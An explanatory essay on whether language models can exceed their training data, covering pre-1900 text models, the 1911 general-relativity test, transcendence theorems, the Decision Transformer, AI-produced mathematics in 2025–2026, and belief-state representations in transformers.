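To estimate how much information from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data, they asked models about events before and after their cutoffs. Another model judged the answers by a strict standard, which required the right year and correct details, and a loose one, which required only the details. The version of talkie tuned for conversation met the loose standard on 53.3% of 719 events before its cutoff and 0.9% (about nine) of 1,025 events after it. None of its answers about later events met the strict standard.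 The untuned base model met the loose standard on only 8.8% of the earlier events, so a model can contain far more information than simple questions bring out. A low leak rate in a weak model is therefore limited evidence that its training data contains few leaks.

The tools used to prepare the text can also introduce modern knowledge. Modern AI programs convert scanned pages to text more accurately than older programs, but Levine and colleagues avoided them after finding that they sometimes insert modern facts. Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge because it normally relies on modern dialogues. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides instead, but had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern assistant from Anthropic, judge the responses. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in bulleted lists.

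Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Each response in its instruction data could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, though modern models still helped write and select some of the examples.

### Physics from before 1900

Leaks matter most when researchers test whether a model can rediscover something. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a series of models on text from before 1900 to see whether they could arrive at the ideas of quantum mechanics and relativity. His main model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens.

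One of Hla's questions to his model concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make each one more energetic, and light below a certain frequency releases none. Waves that deliver energy continuously should not behave like this. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets. According to 张, Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea, but the model did not develop it. Most of its answers failed, usually imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

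The word "pulses" may simply have come from the physics of the late 1890s, when several physicists explained the newly discovered X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, the medium thought to carry light. A model trained on text from before 1900 could have applied the word to another kind of radiation. Some good scientific ideas begin this way, but a model that samples many answers will also make such transfers by accident. A single striking phrase is therefore weak evidence unless it comes up more often than plausible wrong answers.

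Hla then trained some versions further to reason better about such puzzles. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the public description of one of them, explains that he trained it on more physics texts, then on instructions, and then with rewards for reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later one did better. He took the model from the training step at which its test score peaked, which somewhat inflates the score.

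A more basic difficulty is that the rewards have to come from a grader that can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and a grader that can do this for the photoelectric effect probably relies on modern physics. Thousands of rewarded attempts could then steer a model towards ideas missing from its texts. The choice of puzzles also gives the model information. Physics in 1900 had many unsolved problems, and if a prompt presents only the few that led to a revolution, the model doesn't have to identify them itself.

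### Would a model cut off at 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks the test could show whether an AI system has reached general intelligence.

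The choice of year affects what such a test would measure. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He published an early version that year in a German review article. A collection that ran to 1911 and included German physics journals would therefore already contain the central idea, and the model would have to develop it into a theory. An English-only collection like talkie's would probably lack it. Hla's *GPT-1905* trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, so its data also predates special relativity.

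*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models would fail to come up with this central idea. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on a system for proving mathematical theorems, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, planets move in ellipses and Mars is a planet, so Mars moves in an ellipse. Induction infers the rule from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result, as when astronomers explained the odd motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune.

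Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but that neither was enough to produce general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was an unexplained turn of Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A model that adjusts its parameters to reduce error would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding Vulcan would have been a simpler fix than curved spacetime.

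Einstein could not have deduced the equivalence principle, because it was a premise of general relativity. According to Zahavy, he found it by imagining the physical sensations of someone in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. A language model has no such sensations and only handles the words. Zahavy expects world models to make up for this by letting an AI system act in them, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift. After 1912, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann searched for equations that met the requirements they had set. They found nearly the right ones in 1913 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, which took two years to correct. Zahavy is much more optimistic about AI doing this later work, and thinks a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory and find such mistakes.

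Zahavy considers one reply to his argument. Einstein was simplifying physics by explaining inertia and gravity together, so a learner that prefers short explanations might have been drawn to the same idea. Zahavy answers that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect, and that the path to it went through more complicated equations. This is a fair point about a learner that improves in small steps, but it has less force against a system that generates many candidate theories and compares the finished ones.

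Zahavy's account of abduction covers both inferring a hidden cause under known rules, such as an unseen planet, and inventing a new rule, which is rarer. Language models do the first whenever they diagnose a software fault from an error message. Zahavy cites ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, as a test that already requires an abductive leap. By 2026, leading models could solve nearly all the puzzles in its first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap. Zahavy's remaining distinction is that these puzzles need no physical sensation.

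The least certain part of the argument is how much sensation matters. Einstein explained how he found the principle, but not whether he could have found it another way. Nobody had felt what it was like to accelerate through empty space, so he too was combining familiar experiences, and writers before 1907 had described falling, lifts and weight at length. We would need experiments to find out whether descriptions are enough, because the history of one discovery can't settle it. Zahavy also cites the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, but their network had no physics texts to learn from.

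Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-authored the orbit experiment, shares some of Zahavy's doubts but proposes a different remedy. 张 reports that Mullainathan wants models to combine human knowledge, data from the real world and skill in manipulating mathematical objects. He would judge them on how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as on how accurate their predictions are.

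### What a small model's failure can show

Hla's experiments do not test Zahavy's claim, although they may appear to support it. One of his prompts gave the model Einstein's thought experiment with the lift, which is the idea Zahavy considers out of reach for language models. The model only had to work out the consequences, which Zahavy thinks language models can do, so a model that fails there is probably just too weak.

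Luo and colleagues gave several old-text models school science questions, most with four possible answers. GPT-1900 got 36.7% of the easier questions right, and its 23.9% on the harder ones was no better than guessing. Talkie scored 55.8% and 35.6%. These scores understate what the models can do, because some of the questions involve science later than the models' training text and all of them use modern wording. Still, a model that guesses at school science would fail to come up with quantum theory whether or not language models in general can make discoveries.

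The amount and quality of the training text explain much of this weakness. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 58 times as many tokens as talkie and nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900. The old texts are also full of scanning errors, such as "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City" in one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same works, using the same amount of computation. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

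Old-text models may not even represent their own period well. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark released in September, tests models on questions about the past. When it scored models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie's base model led in every category. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than authentic phrasing. But when models had to write out their answers, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model. Talkie imitates the period's style better but has far less information about the period, and discovery requires both.

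Success would therefore be stronger evidence than failure. If a small model trained on data free of later knowledge derived the photoelectric equation, neither its size nor leaked knowledge could explain the result, so it would be strong evidence that language models can reach ideas absent from their training texts. Almost anyone would expect such a model to fail. Failure would mean more if the same model could reproduce discoveries of similar difficulty from before its cutoff when researchers removed those from the training data too, or if larger models that did ordinary physics well still failed.

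Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than current systems, which owe much of their reasoning skill to code and to training on problems with checkable answers. Rewarding old-text models for correct arithmetic and algebra might give them some of that skill without teaching them physics, but researchers would have to check for leaks of later knowledge at every stage.

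A later cutoff avoids some of these problems. *SciTBERT* (2026), released in October, is a family of models trained on papers, patents and web text, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2025. Most of this material was digital from the start. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is also built only from text before the cutoff. But the models are encoders, which learn to fill in missing words and are not built to write long arguments. A similar family of text generators would let researchers choose a discovery, such as one from 2019, and compare the models with cutoffs just before and just after it.

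## Whether a model can outperform the authors of its data

According to a common argument, a language model cannot do better than the people who wrote its training texts, even in principle, because training rewards it for predicting what they wrote. A perfect model would therefore write as they do, mistakes included.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this ceiling argument into a theorem. They imagine several authors who all answer the same kinds of question, with a reward that scores each answer. A randomly chosen author answers each question in the training data. The model with the lowest possible log loss then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the authors would give it, so its own average reward is

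$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the average reward of author $i$ and $k$ is the number of authors. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Suppose three chess players find the best move in 40%, 50% and 60% of positions. A model that predicts their moves perfectly, and samples from its predictions, finds the best move in 50% of positions, which makes it worse than the best player.

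The theorem assumes that every author is equally likely to answer every question, but real authors mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a mechanic each give the right answer 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an exam that is half medicine and half engines, each scores 60%. A model that samples from its predictions also scores 60% if both write about everything, but 90% if each writes only about their own field. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling may not hold without their assumption.

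In this way, even a pure predictor can answer questions in more fields than any one of its authors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and distinguish it from skill denoising (removing errors) and skill generalisation. They trained models on data from simulated experts with different specialisms and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources. But skill selection alone does not let a model beat the best author in that author's own field, so the model in the example is still no better than the doctor at medicine.

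### Averaging out errors

A model might outperform the people who wrote its data because different people make different mistakes. Suppose five chess players must choose between two moves, each picks the better one 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among them picks the better move 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 such players does so about 98% of the time.

Setting a model's temperature close to zero has an effect similar to a vote, because the model then keeps to its most probable move, the one that most players chose. The table compares ordinary sampling with low-temperature sampling in two invented positions.

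| Position | What the players do | Best move, ordinary sampling | Best move, very low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players err in different ways | 50% find the best move, and 10% choose each of five others | 50% | 100% |
| Players fall for the same trap | 40% find the best move, and 60% choose the same mistake | 40% | 0% |

The vote removes errors that differ from player to player, but it makes the model repeat shared errors every time. If a game had only these two kinds of position, a very low temperature would help when players erred in different ways in more than about 44% of positions.

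Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best author in its training data if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer does too. Low-temperature sampling can outperform even a single author, if that author usually answers correctly and otherwise answers at random.

To test the idea, they trained three networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The networks received only the moves and results, without the players' ratings or a picture of the board. One network trained on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

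At the lowest temperature, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, and that they don't all blunder in the same way.

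The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one who does.

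This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three networks, and the count covers mostly openings and endings because most middle-game positions occur only once. A network of this size that plays without a board may also have a limit near 1500 regardless of its training data. The two networks that beat their data both stopped around that level, which fits either explanation.

In a separate test, lowering the temperature improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the benefit isn't limited to chess. The test doesn't show that the models did better than people. Zhang and colleagues say their results are about removing errors and aren't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

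### Joining parts of different trajectories

A model could follow a better course than any of its training trajectories by joining the start of one to the end of another, just as someone who reads accounts of two journeys can plan a third that begins like one and ends like the other. In "Simulators", janus used the Decision Transformer as the main counterexample to the ceiling argument. According to the essay, this model matched the best methods for offline reinforcement learning (learning to act well from a fixed set of recordings), although it had trained on random trajectories.

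The original paper, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), contains both parts of that claim, but in different experiments. The researchers trained a transformer on recordings in which each step lists the reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. When they put a high reward at the start of a sequence, the model continued with actions that tended to accompany such a reward in the recordings.

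They used recordings of random play in a game called Key-to-Door. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and reaches a room with a door, where it gets a reward only if it picked up the key. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | After 1,000 random episodes | After 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Imitating every episode | 1.4 | 1.6 |
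| CQL, a standard offline method | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Imitating only successful episodes | 69.9 | 95.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 71.8 | 94.6 |

The Decision Transformer did about 30 times better than the random program that produced its data, which refutes the simplest form of the ceiling argument. But the random program succeeded 3.1% of the time, so its 10,000 episodes should include about 310 complete examples of success. A program that imitated only those examples did just as well. The model therefore had to pick out good trajectories but did not need to join parts of different ones.

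The Decision Transformer rivalled the best offline methods when it was trained on better recordings. For Atari games, Chen and colleagues used episodes from an agent that was learning to play. For simulated robots, they used recordings of partly skilled agents, in some cases mixed with those of experts. The Decision Transformer had the highest score on most of the robot tasks and was competitive with the strongest rival on three of four Atari games. Janus's sentence merges these results with the ones from random data.

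Two smaller results come closer to what janus had in mind. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of points, and it produced the shortest paths. At each point, its next step was based on the highest reward it predicted was possible from there, which could let it switch from one walk to another. They also report that in the Atari game Seaquest they could prompt the model with a higher score than any recorded episode had reached, which they take as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. Its average score in the game was only 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100 and random play scores 0.

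Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when asking for a high reward succeeds. They prove that the gap between the reward requested and the average reward obtained is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action has an unexpected result, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recordings from any starting point that earned the requested reward, and $H$ is the number of steps. If each action always has the same result and some recordings from every starting point earned the requested reward, the gap is zero. But even a little randomness can make the guarantee useless. If $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.01 and $H$ is 10, the bound on the gap is 102, although the total reward cannot exceed 10.

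When outcomes depend on chance, asking a model for a high reward also selects for luck. Suppose one action always pays 0.9, and another pays 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The players in the training data chose each equally often. When asked for a reward of 1, the model always chooses the second action, because only that action ever paid 1, and it earns 0.1 on average.

A request for 0.9 would solve that problem, but in another of their examples no request works. One action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the players choose it only a tenth of the time. The other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and they choose it the rest of the time, so they earn 0.18 on average. Each action produced half of the payoffs of 1, so a model asked for 1 chooses each action half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, much more than the players but well short of the 0.9 it would earn by always choosing the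 better action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that the method cannot, in general, combine parts of different trajectories, even with unlimited data. In a simplified example, travellers from home go either to the bus stop or to the station, and those who go to the station always take the slow train. Travellers from a hotel go to the station and take the express. No recorded journey from home was fast, so a model asked for a fast journey from home has no basis for choosing between the bus stop and the station.

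Dynamic programming, the usual alternative, works backwards one step at a time. The express leaves from the station, so it is good to be at the station, and therefore good to go there from home. Dynamic programming needs recordings of the individual steps, while the reward-request method needs recordings of whole successful journeys, which may be extremely rare. In one example with no randomness, the number of recordings the reward-request method needs grows as $10^{H/2}$ for a task of $H$ steps, which is 10 billion for 20 steps.

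In the researchers' experiments, dynamic programming did much better than asking for a high reward in mazes where an agent had to combine parts of different recordings. Asking for a high reward worked well when the recordings were already good, as with 25 human demonstrations of a hand manipulating a pen, and was more stable than some of the dynamic programming methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes difficulty joining trajectories as the Decision Transformer's central limitation, and covers later variants designed to overcome it.

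A predictor can easily join pieces of different training examples. On the ring, the counting program builds new walks from steps in many different training walks. It is harder to know which combinations lead to good results. Asking a language model for a brilliant proof is similar to asking the Decision Transformer for a high reward, since the request selects whatever tends to accompany praise in the training data. Janus wrote that the structure of the data as a whole limits what a model can learn, and that this structure might be hard to extract. Later work supports both statements.

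### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The ceiling argument also assumes that predicting a text requires no more ability than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting can require far more. One of his examples is the web page, described in an earlier section, that prints each hash before the message it came from.

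Suppose each hash has 64 characters, drawn from 16 symbols, and each message is one of 1,000 common passwords. A model that treats the characters as random has a loss of 177 on every hash. A model that worked out the hashes of all 1,000 passwords and spread its probability among them would have a loss of 6.9. Log loss therefore rewards an ability that the page's author never needed, because the author started with the message.

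Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened on a certain day. The writer could observe the outcome, but a model has to anticipate it to predict the text well. People make mistakes, and predicting which mistake a particular person will make is harder than making it. Much published text also took hours to draft, while a model has to predict each token with a fixed amount of computation.

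In the discussion below the post, one critic agreed that human ability does not limit the prediction task, but replied that a task's difficulty reveals little about what a system will learn. For example, the fact that people try to predict lottery numbers does not show that they can. A network with limited computation will use it where it lowers the loss most, and for hashes of varied messages that means giving every character an equal chance. The critic also divided human errors into systematic ones, which a model can often predict most easily by following the same reasoning as the person, and random ones, which no realistic system can predict.

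Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting only the claim that training on human text cannot make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. Another reader restated his point as a claim about the direction of training, because better predictions still lower the loss after a model reaches human ability. This follows from the definition of log loss, but how far training can go depends on the data, the network and the available computation. No practical system can exactly predict some texts, such as strong hashes.

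Better prediction does not necessarily produce better output. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of a 1000-rated chess player would also predict the player's blunders, so sampling from it would reproduce them. The model might contain enough knowledge of chess to play much better, but ordinary sampling would not bring this out. Getting it to play its best chess would require prompting it to imitate a stronger player or training it to win.

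### Rewards and search with a checker

Post-training with rewards gives a model an incentive to outperform the people who wrote its training data. The model then trains on its own attempts that an automatic checker has accepted. The chess program AlphaZero learned without any human games.

A checker also removes the weakness of majority voting. In the invented position where most players fall for the same trap, a vote always selects the trap, but a checker that can identify which side wins will select the best move even if only a few attempts produce it.

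The method depends on how likely the model already is to solve the problem. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include a solution, which the checker can pick out. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a solution, so there will almost certainly be nothing to reward. But success on easier problems can change the model enough for it to solve some harder ones, and the process can then repeat.

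The quality of the checker matters just as much. The rules of chess settle who has won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Questions such as the one about the London cabinet have no such checker, so the evidence that models can outperform human authors this way comes mostly from games, programming and mathematics.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

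Mathematics offers the clearest test of whether AI systems can find results that no author of their data had found, but early claims of such results were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions by human authors in existing papers that Bloom had missed. This literature search was still useful.

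The May 2026 result mentioned earlier is much stronger. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta$ above zero. An internal OpenAI model refuted this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured was possible. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog article, the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that the conjectured bound fails for $\delta = 0.014$. The extra factor of $n^{0.014}$ is tiny in practice, reaching 10 only when $n$ is about $10^{71}$.

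Independent mathematicians checked this proof thoroughly. OpenAI sent it to them privately, and nine of them, including Bloom, Sawin and Timothy Gowers, signed a 19-page companion paper. Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The proof is therefore good evidence that an AI system can find a proof no person had found, although, as Mullainathan noted, the system combined ideas already in the literature.

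Other attempts from this period were less reliable. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt discusses the first round of First Proof, a test of AI models on research problems. He estimates that the models together solved about eight of the problems, but says they also produced thousands of pages of "garbage", including proofs with a crucial mistake hidden in a long calculation.

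In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Its model worked for about 88 hours, and formal checking took 17 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A result is evidence that a system went beyond its sources only if outsiders can establish what those sources were.

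The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, including claimed proofs of well-known conjectures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. There were about 9% as many families as problems, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI left some results out.

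Mathematicians have independently checked little of this material so far. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit and that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the outside panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. In mid-October, Mint still described the papers as awaiting independent scrutiny.

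About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These deserve more confidence than the others because the computer's check does not depend on the model's reliability. But the check covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement and its definitions match the original problem, and that the result is new. The mistake in October 2025 was to present results that had already been proved as new.

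Understanding the proofs may take longer than checking them. In the Information Age article, one mathematician said a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

If reviewers confirm even a small part of the collection, the ceiling argument fails for these systems, because nobody had written those proofs before. The May result already shows this for a single problem. But these systems are not pure predictors, so their results do not show what prediction alone can do. The leading models of 2026 have had extensive training by reward, and OpenAI has not published the prompts. The October model also spent hours on each result, and people chose the problems and decided which answers to publish.

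Researchers could separate the effect of reward training from that of prediction and search by giving a base model and its reward-trained version the same unsolved problems, computation and proof checker. Any proofs the base model found would show what prediction and search can do together, and any additional proofs from the reward-trained version would show what the rewards added.

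## What a perfect simulator would require

The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that combined prediction with rewards and long searches. Arguments about prediction alone usually rely on an idealized model, one so good at its training task that it can simulate anything. But a model could be perfect at matching any of three different things: the distribution of texts, the process that writes texts under every condition, or the world that the texts describe.

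Suppose a small-town newspaper has printed a weather entry every day for a century. Each entry gives the date, the name of the summer fair's owner, and one word, "fine" or "wet". The same family has always owned both the paper and the fair, and the paper always prints "fine" for the three days of the fair, although it rains on a third of those days.

A model that matches the texts gives "fine" a probability of 1 on fair days. A model that matches the process would also correctly predict what the paper would print if the family sold the fair. A model that matches the world would give rain a probability of one third on fair days, so its loss on each of those entries would be 0.41, compared with zero for the model that matches the texts. Training on the newspaper therefore pushes a model away from predicting the true weather.

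*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that turns events into training data to a camera. For a language model, this "camera" is everything between an event and the training files, including authors, websites and filters. In an example the paper borrows, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and leaves a screen in front of the security camera that shows the diamond still in place. A perfect predictor of the camera's images would predict a picture of a diamond. A prompt has the same limitation, because it gives the model what the camera recorded, which may differ from what happened.

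Researchers who build video models often want something closer to matching the process. In *WorldFoundry*, Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026) define a generative world model as one that keeps a lasting record of an environment's state and updates it after interventions and new observations. If a user pushes a cup behind a box, the cup should still be there when the box moves ten seconds later. They argue that plausible pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a record.

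### Prompts of zero probability

Matching the texts perfectly does not give the process, because of how conditional probability works. The probability of a continuation is a ratio:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt followed by next})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

No entry in the newspaper names an owner from outside the family. If such an entry has zero probability, the ratio for a prompt that names one is 0/0, which is undefined. One model could print "fine" on fair days whoever owns the fair, while another could print the true weather when the owner is from outside the family. Both match the texts exactly and have the same loss, so the model's behavior on this prompt is underdetermined even when there is no error left to reduce. A neural network still returns probabilities for the prompt, because its last step gives every token some probability, but those probabilities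 come entirely from its inductive bias.

Rare prompts cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model's loss is 0.001 per token above the minimum, averaged over all text. For a kind of passage that makes up a share $s$ of the tokens, the excess could be as high as $0.001/s$. That limit is 0.1 per token for passages that make up 1% of the text, but 1,000 per token for passages that make up one token in a million, which is high enough to allow almost any prediction.

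Almost every string has some probability of appearing on the web, so a model that matched the web's distribution perfectly would define a continuation for almost every prompt. For a very strange prompt, though, the continuation would reflect the people who write such things, and might differ from what the newspaper would have printed.

### Beliefs about hidden causes

A page of text omits most of what caused it, so the best possible predictor has to keep a probability distribution over what the page omits. Researchers call this distribution a belief state, a technical term that does not imply that the model holds opinions.

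*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. The hidden state is which of these three steps comes next. Someone who starts reading in the middle of the sequence has to infer the state from the digits.

Before any digit arrives, each step has a probability of one third. Suppose the reader then sees a 1. The step that prints 1 always produces this digit, the random step produces it half the time, and the step that prints 0 never does. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the process has just taken the step that prints 1, in which case the random step comes next. Otherwise the process goes back to printing 0. The general rule for this update is

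$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief state, $\eta'$ is the new one, and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities that the process prints $x$ and moves from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the rule to a few sequences.

| Digits so far | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
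|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of the rows give the same chance for the next digit but different chances for the digit after that, so a predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose information it needs one step later. Tracking the process also takes more states than running it. The process has three, but an ideal reader passes through seven belief states, including the three in which it is certain of the process's current state.

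Shai and co-workers then looked for belief states inside transformers. They trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints three kinds of token. A reader of this process can remain uncertain about its hidden state indefinitely, and the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer to the correct belief state for each input, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80% of cases left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to a point.

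Mess3 can't show whether the network kept more than next-token probabilities, because each Mess3 belief state gives different next-token probabilities. A second process generates two random binary digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's internal representations with distances between the correct belief states and found an R² of 0.95, versus 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions that it needed only for later tokens, although the researchers had to combine activity from all its layers to find them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks contain the same geometry.

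Each of these networks was trained on the process it tracked. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models can also track an unfamiliar process. They gave six open models, with no further training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They invented 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

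The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the models' later-layer activity at the last ten letters to encode a different belief state, the predictions shifted to those the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is good evidence that a language model can work out a rule from its prompt and follow the hidden state of a process absent from its training data.

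But the tracking was far from perfect. On a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a program that uses only the last three to five letters. The smallest model often did no better than a program that uses only the last letter. Predictions read from the models' internal activity were usually better than those in their output. Balcells and colleagues chose processes with little randomness, and caution that the probes may be picking up some other feature from which the belief states can be calculated.

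### Many hidden parts

Real situations have many hidden parts, which are harder to track when they are linked. Suppose a story establishes that either Anna or Ben, but not both, stole a letter. A predictor that tracks each suspect separately gives each a one-half probability of guilt, but loses the information that exactly one of them did it. If the story then reveals that Anna was abroad, the predictor lowers her probability to zero but leaves Ben's at one half, even though he must be guilty.

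A predictor that tracks every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of processes. In Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*, each training sequence combined five hidden processes with three-dimensional states. Tracking all the combinations takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. The transformers received only the combined tokens, with no sign that there were five processes, and learned to use about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

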